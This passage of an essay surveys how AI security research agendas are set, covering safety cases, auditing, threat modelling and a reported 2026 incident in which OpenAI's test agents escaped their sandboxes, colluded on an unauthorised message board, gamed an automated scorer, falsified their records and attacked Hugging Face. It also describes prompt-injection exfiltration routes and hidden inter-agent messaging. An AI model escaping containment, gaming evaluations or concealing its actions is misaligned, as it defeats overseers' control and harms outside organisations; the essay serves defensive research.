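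The clinic lacks a counterpart of the 3/n bound for attacks. No accepted rule turns one team's failure into an estimate of how likely a better-equipped team is to succeed. The 3/n bound works because every trial is a random draw from the same population, but attackers and their ideas are not random draws. This gap is therefore itself an open problem. A first step would be a method that uses the failures of early teams to predict how often later teams succeed.

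Until someone finds such a method, the clinic can change the design so that it has to justify a different claim. Suppose patients have to log in, and the software around the agent opens only the logged-in patient's record. No message can then make the agent disclose anyone else's record, because the agent never has access to it. The clinic now needs evidence about ordinary access control, which engineers know how to review, but the agent can no longer help a doctor with a question about several patients.

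### Agendas that start from a claim

Researchers can write a safety case before they have the evidence, to see which parts are missing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, did this in 2025 in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its output. The argument that the agent is safe rests on four claims: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest while in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. Buhl and colleagues then identified the open problems that must be solved to make the argument convincing. Readers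 can see why each problem is on the list, because solving it would support a particular step in the argument.

The US National Academies published a broader agenda in 2025, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, which covers physical systems such as cars and aircraft. It starts from the problem that safety engineers need evidence about rare and serious failures, while machine-learning researchers mostly report average performance on a test set. The clinic has the same difficulty with its one-in-a-million target, even without an attacker.

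OpenAI turned to safety cases after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. That September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

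In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to work on training, containment and monitoring. For example, it wants them to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only under test would undermine most of the other evidence. It also wants them to try to break into every service a model could reach during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the deployment of a finished model. OpenAI says the guidelines reflect what it has learned so far, so the list partly reflects problems the company has recently had, and other developers may have gaps that OpenAI has not run into.

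By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. The company therefore relies heavily on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, during training, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. The clinic made a similar decision when it restricted the agent's access to records. When developers lack evidence about a model, they restrict what it can reach and collect evidence about the restrictions.

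The same month, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Apollo Research, one of the four, studies whether AI systems work covertly against their developers. As the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for it.
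- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Apollo or OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence if a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, so Apollo has to know whether such planning is detectable before it can interpret the record. OpenAI treats detectability as unfinished research and says it is developing better ways to measure it. An assurance case can help researchers decide which problem to work on first, since weak evidence for one claim may undermine the evidence for several others.

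### Auditing as a research problem

Sometimes the evidence exists, but the person who needs it can't see or check it. Auditing, the part of assurance in which an outsider checks the claims, has become a research topic in its own right. The experts behind the Irregular and RAND agenda ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) identifies four barriers to a good market in assurance by outside firms: unclear quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. Officials studied the UK market rather than starting from a claim about any AI system. They drew on an economic analysis, discussions with industry, regulators and assurance firms, and commissioned research on how the market might interact with the EU's AI Act. They also worked with the Alan Turing Institute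 to study the skills auditors need. Since they asked what was holding back an industry, it's unsurprising that much of their answer concerns training and professional standards.

But the barriers do include research problems. Customers can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Officials considered certifying the people who do assurance, their processes or their firms, and decided to start with the people, partly because certifying a process might suggest agreement on best practice that doesn't exist. Before an audit method can sensibly be certified, someone has to show that it finds the faults it is supposed to find.

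The government's consortium for carrying out the roadmap divides this work among its members. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the work on the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are central to the work on innovation and measurement.

Access to information is a harder problem. An auditor may need to know the system's intended limits, its training data and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, how the developer monitors and changes the system after release, and who is responsible for it. Some audits need only documents, while others need full access to the system's inner workings. Developers may refuse because the material is confidential, or because they fear that handing over more than necessary would weaken their security. This fear is reasonable when the material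 includes model weights, which someone might steal. The technical problem is how to let an auditor check a property of a system without being able to take its secrets. The AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted the use of secure enclaves, protected environments where an evaluation can run, for this purpose.

OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo show how the terms of access can limit what an audit establishes. Apollo is to send six people for four months. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish the same finding independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A reader may therefore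 get a conclusion without the evidence for it, which an assurance case is supposed to prevent.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. According to Constantin, the company had asked for this kind of check in September, when it wanted assessors to find out whether a team had actually followed the conditions of a safety case.

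Auditors and developers disagree about access partly because nobody knows how much an auditor needs to reach a given level of confidence. Researchers could study this by planting a known flaw in a system, giving several teams different amounts of access, and recording which teams find it. Both sides could then use the results to negotiate access instead of relying on intuition.

Evidence is also missing for claims about how capable a model is. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes an OpenAI proposal that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a capability threshold. To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges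 that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify. A rival or regulator would therefore have no independent way to check a claim that a model is still below the threshold.

### Claims that nobody wrote

An assurance team can look for evidence only about things someone has thought of. Suppose the clinic's agent can load pictures from the web for use in its letters. A hostile message gets it to request a picture from a web address that contains a patient's diagnosis, and the attacker reads the diagnosis in the server's logs. This would violate the clinic's main claim. But testers who search only letters and replies for disclosures will count such a trial as clean, and won't find the problem even if they run three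 million of them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, involving a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Good results on the existing evaluations would have been accurate but would still have given the company false confidence.

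In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi worries that OpenAI's September guidelines rely too much on listing risks. Even if the company did everything on its list, thezvi doubts that this would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is a serious objection to using safety cases to set a research agenda, because a risk missing from the safety case won't produce a research problem.

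People who write assurance cases reply that the completeness of the list is itself a claim that others can challenge. OpenAI's guidelines include a heading on whether the account of remaining risks is complete. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese news site, the guidelines also call for a dissent report, in which someone else looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must answer the report, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

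Some outside assessors can also look beyond the claims they were given. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, looking for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed scope. Transluce, another of the four assessors, will study what OpenAI's alignment evaluations fail to cover. OpenAI hopes the assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Von Arx makes a related case for letting assessors interview employees, who can point out what the assessors are missing.

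These measures help, but a dissenter who works for the same company may share its assumptions, and an assessor on a short contract can follow up only a few suspicions. A stronger reply is that some evidence covers attacks nobody has imagined. If the clinic's agent has no web access and can open only one patient's record, it can't leak another patient's diagnosis through a picture, even if nobody anticipated that attack. But that assurance lasts only as long as the restrictions hold. OpenAI now says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

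Assurance teams therefore still need people who try to break systems. When attackers or accidents reveal a failure that no claim covered, the team can add a claim and look for evidence about it in the next system. OpenAI did this with the long-running model, using the model's failures to build new evaluations before restoring limited access.

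## How researchers anticipate attacks on systems not yet in use

Broken defences and accidents reveal problems only after someone has built the system. Researchers who want to start sooner model the threats to a planned system, write scenarios, scan the horizon for new developments, or extrapolate from measured capabilities. These methods can give defenders more time to prepare, but they can also produce long lists of attacks that never happen. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, which provides a real case for checking what researchers had anticipated in several agendas.

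### Threat modelling

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. To build one for a planned system, designers draw its parts and the connections between them, and mark the parts they trust. At each connection, they ask what would happen if an attacker had written whatever arrives there. This produces a list of attacks, which they compare with the defences they plan. Any attack without a known defence is a candidate for a research agenda.

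Suppose the clinic whose agent answers patients' messages also wants the agent to order medicines from a pharmacy's agent. The diagram now has a path from any patient's message, through the clinic's agent, to the pharmacy's. A patient could write a sentence that has no effect on the clinic's agent but that the pharmacy's agent, when it receives the repeated text, mistakes for an order from the clinic. The clinic and the pharmacy have each tested only their own agent, so neither would have found this attack. The open problem is how an agent can tell a trusted organisation's request from a stranger's words that the organisation's agent has repeated.

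In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to networks of agents in general. Agents in these networks make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another directly or through something they share. They argue that safe agents can therefore combine into an unsafe system, so nobody can establish the security of the whole by checking its parts one at a time. The researchers deliberately describe threats that this structure makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice.

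One such threat is secret collusion, in which agents hide messages to each other inside ordinary-looking text. Another is a coordinated attack whose individual steps look harmless. A jailbreak or an injected instruction might also spread from agent to agent, and one agent's failure might cause others that depend on it to fail. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sort the resulting research problems under six headings: the design of the agents' environment, the origin of data, protocols, monitoring, containment, and working out which agent did what. They revised the paper in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

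Threat modelling gets harder as systems grow. A system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 719,400 for 1,200. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, suggest that analysts may need AI to help them model systems of this size, but then someone has to check the AI. A diagram of the system also shows only the connections its designers know about.

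### Scenario writing

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues used scenarios, short stories about attacks that could happen, to explain how criminals, terrorists and governments might exploit AI. They held a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 with experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and then did further research. They considered only technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years.

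One group of researchers began with general properties of AI, such as that an AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person and that its owner can run many copies of it. They then asked how each property would change an attacker's choices. In spear phishing, a criminal sends a message tailored to one victim. This works better than a generic message, but researching the victim takes skilled labour, so criminals have had to choose between a few convincing messages and many poor ones. If AI does the research cheaply and at scale, more criminals can send convincing messages, including to people who were previously not worth the effort.

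Finally, the researchers illustrated their reasoning with fictional scenarios. In one, an AI system infers from an administrator's online profile that she likes model trains. She opens a brochure for a train set, and malware in it steals her password for the robot that guards her building. Other scenarios describe software that finds and exploits flaws in programs, a large group of agents that overwhelm a website by imitating human visitors, and a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister.

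Scenario writers therefore combine the general properties of a technology with expert knowledge to describe a chain of events. A defender can then look for the event that is easiest to prevent. For instance, the brochure would have done less harm if the administrator had controlled the robot from a separate computer. But added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as written, even though it makes the story more vivid. Brundage and colleagues say that their scenarios are not definitive forecasts or a complete list.

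They also proposed four priority areas for research: learning from computer security, reconsidering how openly researchers publish, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technical and policy measures. These areas are much broader than the stories, so a funder would still have had to work out which projects to pay for.

### Horizon scanning

Joinson (2026), in *CRANE Technology Trends Presentation*, describes horizon scanning as the systematic early detection of signals across technology, policy and society. It is a first step in foresight, the larger process in which people interpret the signals, choose priorities and prepare decisions. CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, ran a foresight process from September 2025 to May 2026. According to CRANE's report, its staff looked for technologies that will matter to cybersecurity in five to ten years by doing desk research,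 surveying experts in successive rounds, holding workshops and combining the results. The survey helped CRANE choose which technologies to study further, and CRANE expects funding calls on them to follow.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has used foresight to anticipate cybersecurity threats for 2030. It developed its method in 2021 and first used it the following year, according to its *Foresight booklet*. After an eight-month exercise, it published a ranking of the top ten threats in *Cybersecurity Threats Fast Forward 2030*. Tampering with the components that software depends on came first, advanced disinformation campaigns second, a shortage of skills eighth and AI abuse tenth.

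ENISA ordered the threats mainly by impact and likelihood. According to SC Media, the top four all received the maximum score for likelihood because they already exist. Suppose, for example, that experts rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A familiar attack with likelihood 5 and impact 4 scores 20, while an attack nobody has seen yet, with likelihood 2 and impact 5, scores 10. This is a sensible way to decide what to protect now, but it puts unfamiliar attacks near the bottom of a list meant to cover future threats.

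The ranking also changed a lot when ENISA repeated the exercise, still looking ahead to 2030. In *Skills shortage and unpatched systems soar to high-ranking 2030 cyber threats*, the agency moved the skills shortage from eighth place to second, and the exploitation of out-of-date systems entered the list in fourth place. Tampering with software components stayed first, although its combined score fell, according to Infosecurity Europe's *Supply Chain Attacks Top Cyber Threat for 2030*. Neither skills shortages nor out-of-date software was new in 2024, so some of the movement probably reflects how the experts judged the threats rather than a change in the threats.

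Jenkins and colleagues ran a much shorter exercise. In March 2026, thirty experts from universities, companies and governments met for three days in Valencia. The organisers began with an overview of AI agents, using a personal assistant called OpenClaw as an example, and then split the experts into three groups. On the first day, the groups imagined future uses of agents and the security and privacy issues that might follow. On the second day, they discussed why these issues would be hard to solve, and on the third day, they discussed what researchers, developers and policymakers should do. Each day, participants wrote down ideas alone, clustered them in small groups and then merged the clusters. Jenkins and colleagues also used a language model to summarise the moderators' notes and group similar themes.

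The paper groups its problems under four themes: legal responsibility, consent and data, human oversight and vulnerability, and recovery from failure. It does not rank them. They include:

- *Consent.* An agent that tries to book a restaurant gives the user's address to the first one. If the booking fails and the agent tries another, the first restaurant still has the address. Nobody has a good way to ask permission for a chain of steps that may branch or fail.
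- *Tracing errors.* Investigators need records to find out why a medical agent made a mistake, but the records may contain intimate details about patients.
- *Auditing.* An agent may pass a test and then behave differently after an update, or when other agents talk to it.
- *Cascades.* One faulty agent may trigger failures in others, including agents that belong to other people.

A scan like this draws on the participants' knowledge to produce a list of concerns. It is quick and can cover many topics, but the results depend heavily on who is invited and on the opening example. An example about a personal assistant probably encourages people to think about users and their data.

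### Extrapolation from measured capabilities

Researchers can also measure what AI systems do now and project the trend forward. The Paris Peace Forum cites tests by national AI security institutes, which record the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete without human help. Length here usually means the time that a skilled person would need. If the length is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

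h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d).

Suppose models can now do two-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks they can do doubles every six months. They would reach 40-hour tasks, a full working week, in about 26 months. If the length doubled every four months, they would get there in about 17. This method uses a series of measurements to give a rough date by which defenders should be ready, which none of the other methods provides. The date depends heavily on the doubling time, which may change.

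The choice of test matters as well. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues noted that the best image classifiers had improved in about five years from labelling around 70% of test images correctly to 98%, better than the human benchmark of 95%. But they warned against reading too much into this, because researchers often study a task because it is tractable.

A trend in capability cannot show whether a model will attack something without being asked. After the July attack, OpenAI tried to measure this by testing how readily a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The same model can therefore be far more or less dangerous depending on how people run it.

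### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the cyber capabilities of several models when the attack happened. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do, and it ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

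Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

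The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their account leaves out some activity, but its main facts agree with OpenAI's.

An earlier prediction should count as more than vaguely correct only if someone who took it seriously would have built or monitored OpenAI's test environment differently.

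| Agenda | What it anticipated | How it differed from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Automated hacking; crowds and swarms of AI systems | Covered only attacks that a person or organisation intends |
| ENISA, first ranking | AI abuse, in tenth place | None of the ten titles mentions agents |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, revised April 2026 | Swarm attacks; agents colluding through a shared message board; containment | In the message-board example, the agents have hidden backdoors and disguise their messages |
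| Jenkins and colleagues, workshop in March 2026 | Cascades; agents attacking other agents; escape of an agent under test | Gave the escape of an agent under test a single sentence |

ENISA's entry fails the test because "AI abuse" covers almost anything. The sentence in Jenkins and colleagues' paper also fails, because it identifies the right event but not how an agent might get out, and because the paper appeared only in July.

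Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report did better on autonomous cyber attacks, which it expected, though not within the right period. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from West Point, dates the first documented one to September 2025, more than two years after the report's five-year window closed. The report could not have anticipated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, because it left the study of unintended harm to AI safety researchers. That intrusion looked deliberate, but no person had wanted it. OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, CyberScoop reports. Such a problem can easily be neglected if each field assumes that it belongs to the other.

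Schroeder de Witt and colleagues came closest. A figure in their paper shows two agents using a shared message board to coordinate secretly against a human user. They also argued that agents can coordinate through anything they share, and that testing each agent separately will not reveal this. Someone designing OpenAI's environment who had read the paper would have had good reason to ask what the supposedly isolated agents shared. All of them could use a software service that did not keep its users apart, so the paper appears to have anticipated the mechanism.

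They were less accurate about the circumstances. They worried about coordination that monitors could not recognise even by reading every message, but the July agents wrote to one another fairly openly. The paper also recommends red-team exercises in sandboxes before developers deploy their agents, but the attack on Hugging Face started in a sandbox.

### Warnings and surprises

There is little sign that anyone acted on the multi-agent agenda in time. OpenAI had anticipated escape to some extent, since it designed its environment to control outgoing connections. The subject was also attracting official interest by April 2026, when the National Academies met partly to identify new kinds of AI security problem. But three months is very little time to build a working defence against a newly published problem.

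OpenAI soon had better evidence than any agenda could provide. On May 12, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the agents' message board and the forbidden access. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the service behind the board. The next day, an alert led staff to a cyber evaluation in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. Agents kept using their administrator access until July 4, when the service failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing too soon, on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible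 for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Researchers can also find problems early by collecting such near misses. METR, which employs two of the investigators, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track these incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones. This takes less imagination than writing scenarios, but it depends on companies noticing incidents and being willing to disclose them.

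Even people who study these risks for a living did not foresee the details. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got wrong when she joined the investigation, even though she already knew an attack had taken place. She expected that a few agents had broken out separately. She doubted reports that they were leaving each other notes, and assumed they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they tried to falsify their own records.

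### Predictions that have not come true

Some predicted attacks have not happened so far. Brundage and colleagues anticipated that attackers might use a cleaning robot to assassinate a minister, or crash self-driving cars by altering a few pixels in a stop sign. No such assassination has been publicly reported, and there is no well-known criminal case of the stop-sign attack. It is hard to say why. The technology may not be ready, or attackers may have easier methods. A warning can also prevent the attack it describes, so a prediction that has not come true may still have been sound.

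ENISA's list of threats for 2030 cannot be checked yet. ComplexDiscovery's *Cybersecurity in the Next Decade* lists all 21, including disruption of public blockchains and attacks on the systems that emergency services rely on. Because the threats are broad and none has a stated test, ENISA will almost certainly be able to claim some successes in 2030. A fairer check would require forecasters to write down beforehand what would count as a correct prediction and by when.

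Anyone judging how well researchers anticipate attacks would have to count the ones they missed. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and flaws in the goals of autonomous systems as unresolved weaknesses of AI. They did not list prompt injection, because it depends on models that follow written instructions, and few people then used such models for anything important.

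### Slow research and fast systems

CRANE's first scan took about nine months. Funding calls come after the scan, and research projects then often last three years or more. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face started sixty days after the first note from one OpenAI agent to others.

Extrapolation shows how much AI systems can change during a research project. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in three years, or 512-fold if it doubles every four months. A team that designs a defence against today's agents may finish it after people have stopped using those agents.

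Researchers can respond by choosing problems that will outlast any particular model. They are likely to be studying how to stop agents from coordinating through a shared service for years, perhaps longer than how to block a particular wording. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compare their approach to the principle of least privilege, described by computer scientists in 1975, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. After the attack, OpenAI concluded that this principle still matters, along with separating systems and checking identities, but warned against relying on any single control.

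But durable problems tend to be general, and the general predictions failed the practical test. "AI abuse" will still be a threat in 2030, but an engineer can't tell from the phrase what to change. A prediction about a specific product is much more useful, but only while the product lasts. Describing a mechanism, such as coordination through shared services, is probably the best compromise.

The other response is to repeat the quicker methods more often. A developer can redo its threat model before every large training run, which takes far less time than a research project. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and to use their own AI agents to test constantly whether their defences still work.

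Slower research will still be needed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In August 2026, Cotra wrote that leading agents would probably be able, within six months, to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. Most funders would need longer than that to select a research team.

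## Expert meetings and hard-problem lists

Funders who want help choosing research problems often convene a few dozen experts with different views about what matters, and the organisers publish a single list months or years later. US agencies have drawn up such lists for computer security since the 1990s, and organisers of meetings on AI security now follow much the same procedure. The older lists are worth studying because enough time has passed to see what became of them.

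### How a meeting produces a list

Whoever commissions a hard-problem list decides what question it answers. The INFOSEC Research Council was a roundtable of US agencies that funded information security research, including the National Security Agency, DARPA and NSF. For its *Hard Problem List* (2005), the council chose problems that mattered to its members' missions. An earlier council list included information security for mobile warfare, which a group of professors would probably not have proposed.

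The organisers then decide whom to invite. In November 2003 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university, industrial and government researchers, held a four-day conference on trustworthy computing in Virginia. DeMillo and Spafford, who chaired it, recall in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* (2024) that 220 people applied by sending in a statement, and that the steering committee chose 50, aiming for a mix of expertise, backgrounds and seniority. An open call like this lets in people the organisers don't already know.

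Fifty people can argue for four days, but much larger meetings are better suited to collecting experience. More than 400 people joined a NIST workshop on how to respond to AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST used the workshop to find gaps in its guidance and plan new documents, which doesn't require participants to agree on what matters most.

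Next, the experts propose problems. At the CRA conference, they formed new groups each morning without having to explain their choices. Each group chose its own method. Some took straw polls or wrote position statements, and others used role-play to explore how success or failure would affect people. The organisers promised not to attribute comments to individuals, in order to encourage risky ideas.

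This produces far too many proposals, so someone has to merge those that overlap. Merging can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 experts each vote for one problem. Thirteen choose poisoned training data, nine choose how an AI agent proves its identity, and eight choose what an agent may access. Poisoned training data wins, but if the organisers had merged the two agent problems into "access control for agents", that entry would have won by 17 votes to 13. Merging also makes entries broader. In 2025 the US National Academies put tracing the origin of information, social media and disinformation into one entry, although a researcher who tracks the sources of military data and one who detects faked videos may have little in common.

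The experts also have to cut proposals, either by voting or by arguing until most of the group agrees. The CRA conference started with scores of candidate problems and ended with four. Participants voted, but the votes did not always settle the matter. The organisers didn't require consensus, though the group reached it. Two of the problems they dropped, how safety relates to security and how to build a sound theory of privacy, were still unsolved twenty years later, so a problem's absence from the final list is weak evidence that it is unimportant or easy.

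Finally, a few people write the text, usually after the meetings have ended. For the Department of Homeland Security's *A Roadmap for Cybersecurity Research* (2009), officials gathered material over 15 months through three regional workshops, two remote sessions on each topic and many rounds of editing by the participants. Staff at SRI International, a research institute under contract to the department, organised the sessions and produced the final document. The council asked seven outside experts to review its 2005 list, but did not show them the final draft or ask them to endorse its conclusions. An expert named in the acknowledgements therefore may not agree with the list.

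### From twelve problems to ten

The council's first list contained twelve hard problems, meaning problems whose solution would remove a major barrier to effective information security. In a 2005 document, the council wrote that it had composed the list in 1997 and released a draft in 1999. *Infosec Research Council Hard Problems List* (Maughan, 2006), a set of slides by an official at the Department of Homeland Security, gives nearly the same dates and adds that the council had existed only since 1996. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) dates the list to 1995, which is probably a mistake. By Maughan's account the council did not yet exist in 1995, and the Academies, who say the original list is hard to find, refer readers to the council's 2005 document.

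Nine of the twelve problems were about functions that a secure system needs, such as detecting intruders and withstanding denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that others can't use it. The other three were about how people build systems: combining components securely, developing software to a very high standard of assurance, and measuring security.

When the council replaced the list in 2005, it explained what had happened to each problem. Products for keeping communications secret were already on sale, for instance, but they relied on a way to manage cryptographic keys and check who was communicating, so the council narrowed "communications security" to managing identities on a global scale. Researchers had also built systems that caught many attacks earlier detectors missed, but few organisations had installed them, and commercial products still raised many false alarms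 and missed real attacks. The council replaced general intrusion detection with narrower problems, including attacks by insiders. It warned that dropping a problem from the list did not mean anyone had solved it. In some cases researchers had done the hardest part, but the more expensive work of turning it into products had just begun.

To get onto the 2005 list, a problem had to be critical to government systems and unlikely to be solved within five to ten years without a concerted research effort. The council left out anything that existing or emerging government systems, or commercial systems already in production, were expected to solve. It also left out questions of law, policy and economics, while accepting that these would affect how much good a technical solution did. Eight problems remained:

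- managing identities on a global scale
- insiders who misuse their access
- keeping time-critical systems available
- building large secure systems
- understanding attacks and tracing who is responsible
- tracking where information came from
- security that does not sacrifice privacy
- measuring the security of a whole organisation

For each problem, the council added a definition, a description of the threat and some ways to measure progress. It wanted organisations to limit the danger of insider attacks on computer networks as effectively as they already did in buildings. That goal is fairly modest, and an organisation could at least try to check whether it had met it. The council avoided citing anyone's research so as not to show a preference.

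The Department of Homeland Security kept all eight problems for its 2009 roadmap and added three: how to evaluate a system throughout its life, how to fight malicious software, and how to make security usable. The only reason it gave was that they seemed particularly important for the future. It listed the eleven from broad questions about whole systems to more specific ones, again without ranking them by importance, and put usability last because it affects all the others. Each problem came with research plans for the near, medium and long term. The department expected agencies to pick the parts that suited their needs and to coordinate so that together they covered everything.

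By 2025 the council was dormant, and a committee of the National Academies drew up a new list of ten hard problems. It asked for well-defined problems where progress would significantly improve the safety and resilience of computer systems. The committee excluded better encryption algorithms, which would be useful but would hardly make systems more resilient. It also excluded the international politics behind ransomware, because the solution lies outside computing. But it included the economic and legal incentives of software suppliers, which the council had set aside in 2005. Suppliers are seldom liable for even the worst products, and customers can't easily see which products are secure, so suppliers may not profit from better engineering.

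### The problems that keep returning

The lists use different names for similar problems, so the matches below are approximate. The table also includes the four grand challenges from the CRA's 2003 conference.

| Problem | First list | 2003 conference | 2005 list | 2009 roadmap | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring security or risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building large, trustworthy systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
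| Keeping systems available under attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |
| Security that ordinary people can use | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and understanding attacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Within operational security |
| Tracing the origin of information | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks by insiders | No | No | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |
| Weaknesses particular to AI models | No | No | No | No | Yes |

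Measuring security and building large, trustworthy systems appear on every list. Both problems are clearly difficult, but their recurrence is weaker evidence of importance than it looks, because the people who wrote the later lists had read the earlier ones, and some had worked on them. Peter Neumann, for example, reviewed the 2005 list and was a leading editor of the 2009 roadmap. Broad problems also tend to stay on the lists because nobody can say when researchers have solved them.

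Measuring security remains hard for good reasons, though. As the National Academies point out, an engineer can calculate a rope's strength and then test it by pulling, but no comparable test predicts how well a computer system will resist attack. Attacks aren't random like the events an insurer deals with, many systems share components that could fail together, and some of the facts about attackers are secret. The clinic that wanted to know whether its AI agent could resist hostile messages had the same difficulty. Slow progress on measurement also holds back the other problems, because researchers struggle to show that a new method makes systems safer.

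AI first got its own entry in 2025, as the ninth of the ten problems. The committee asked how to find the weaknesses of a model whose behaviour comes from training data, how to make models easier to audit, and how to control them while they run. It mentioned poisoned data and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. But the same entry also covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and the risks of giving people's work to autonomous systems. A funder choosing between AI security projects would need a much more detailed list.

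### Four grand challenges

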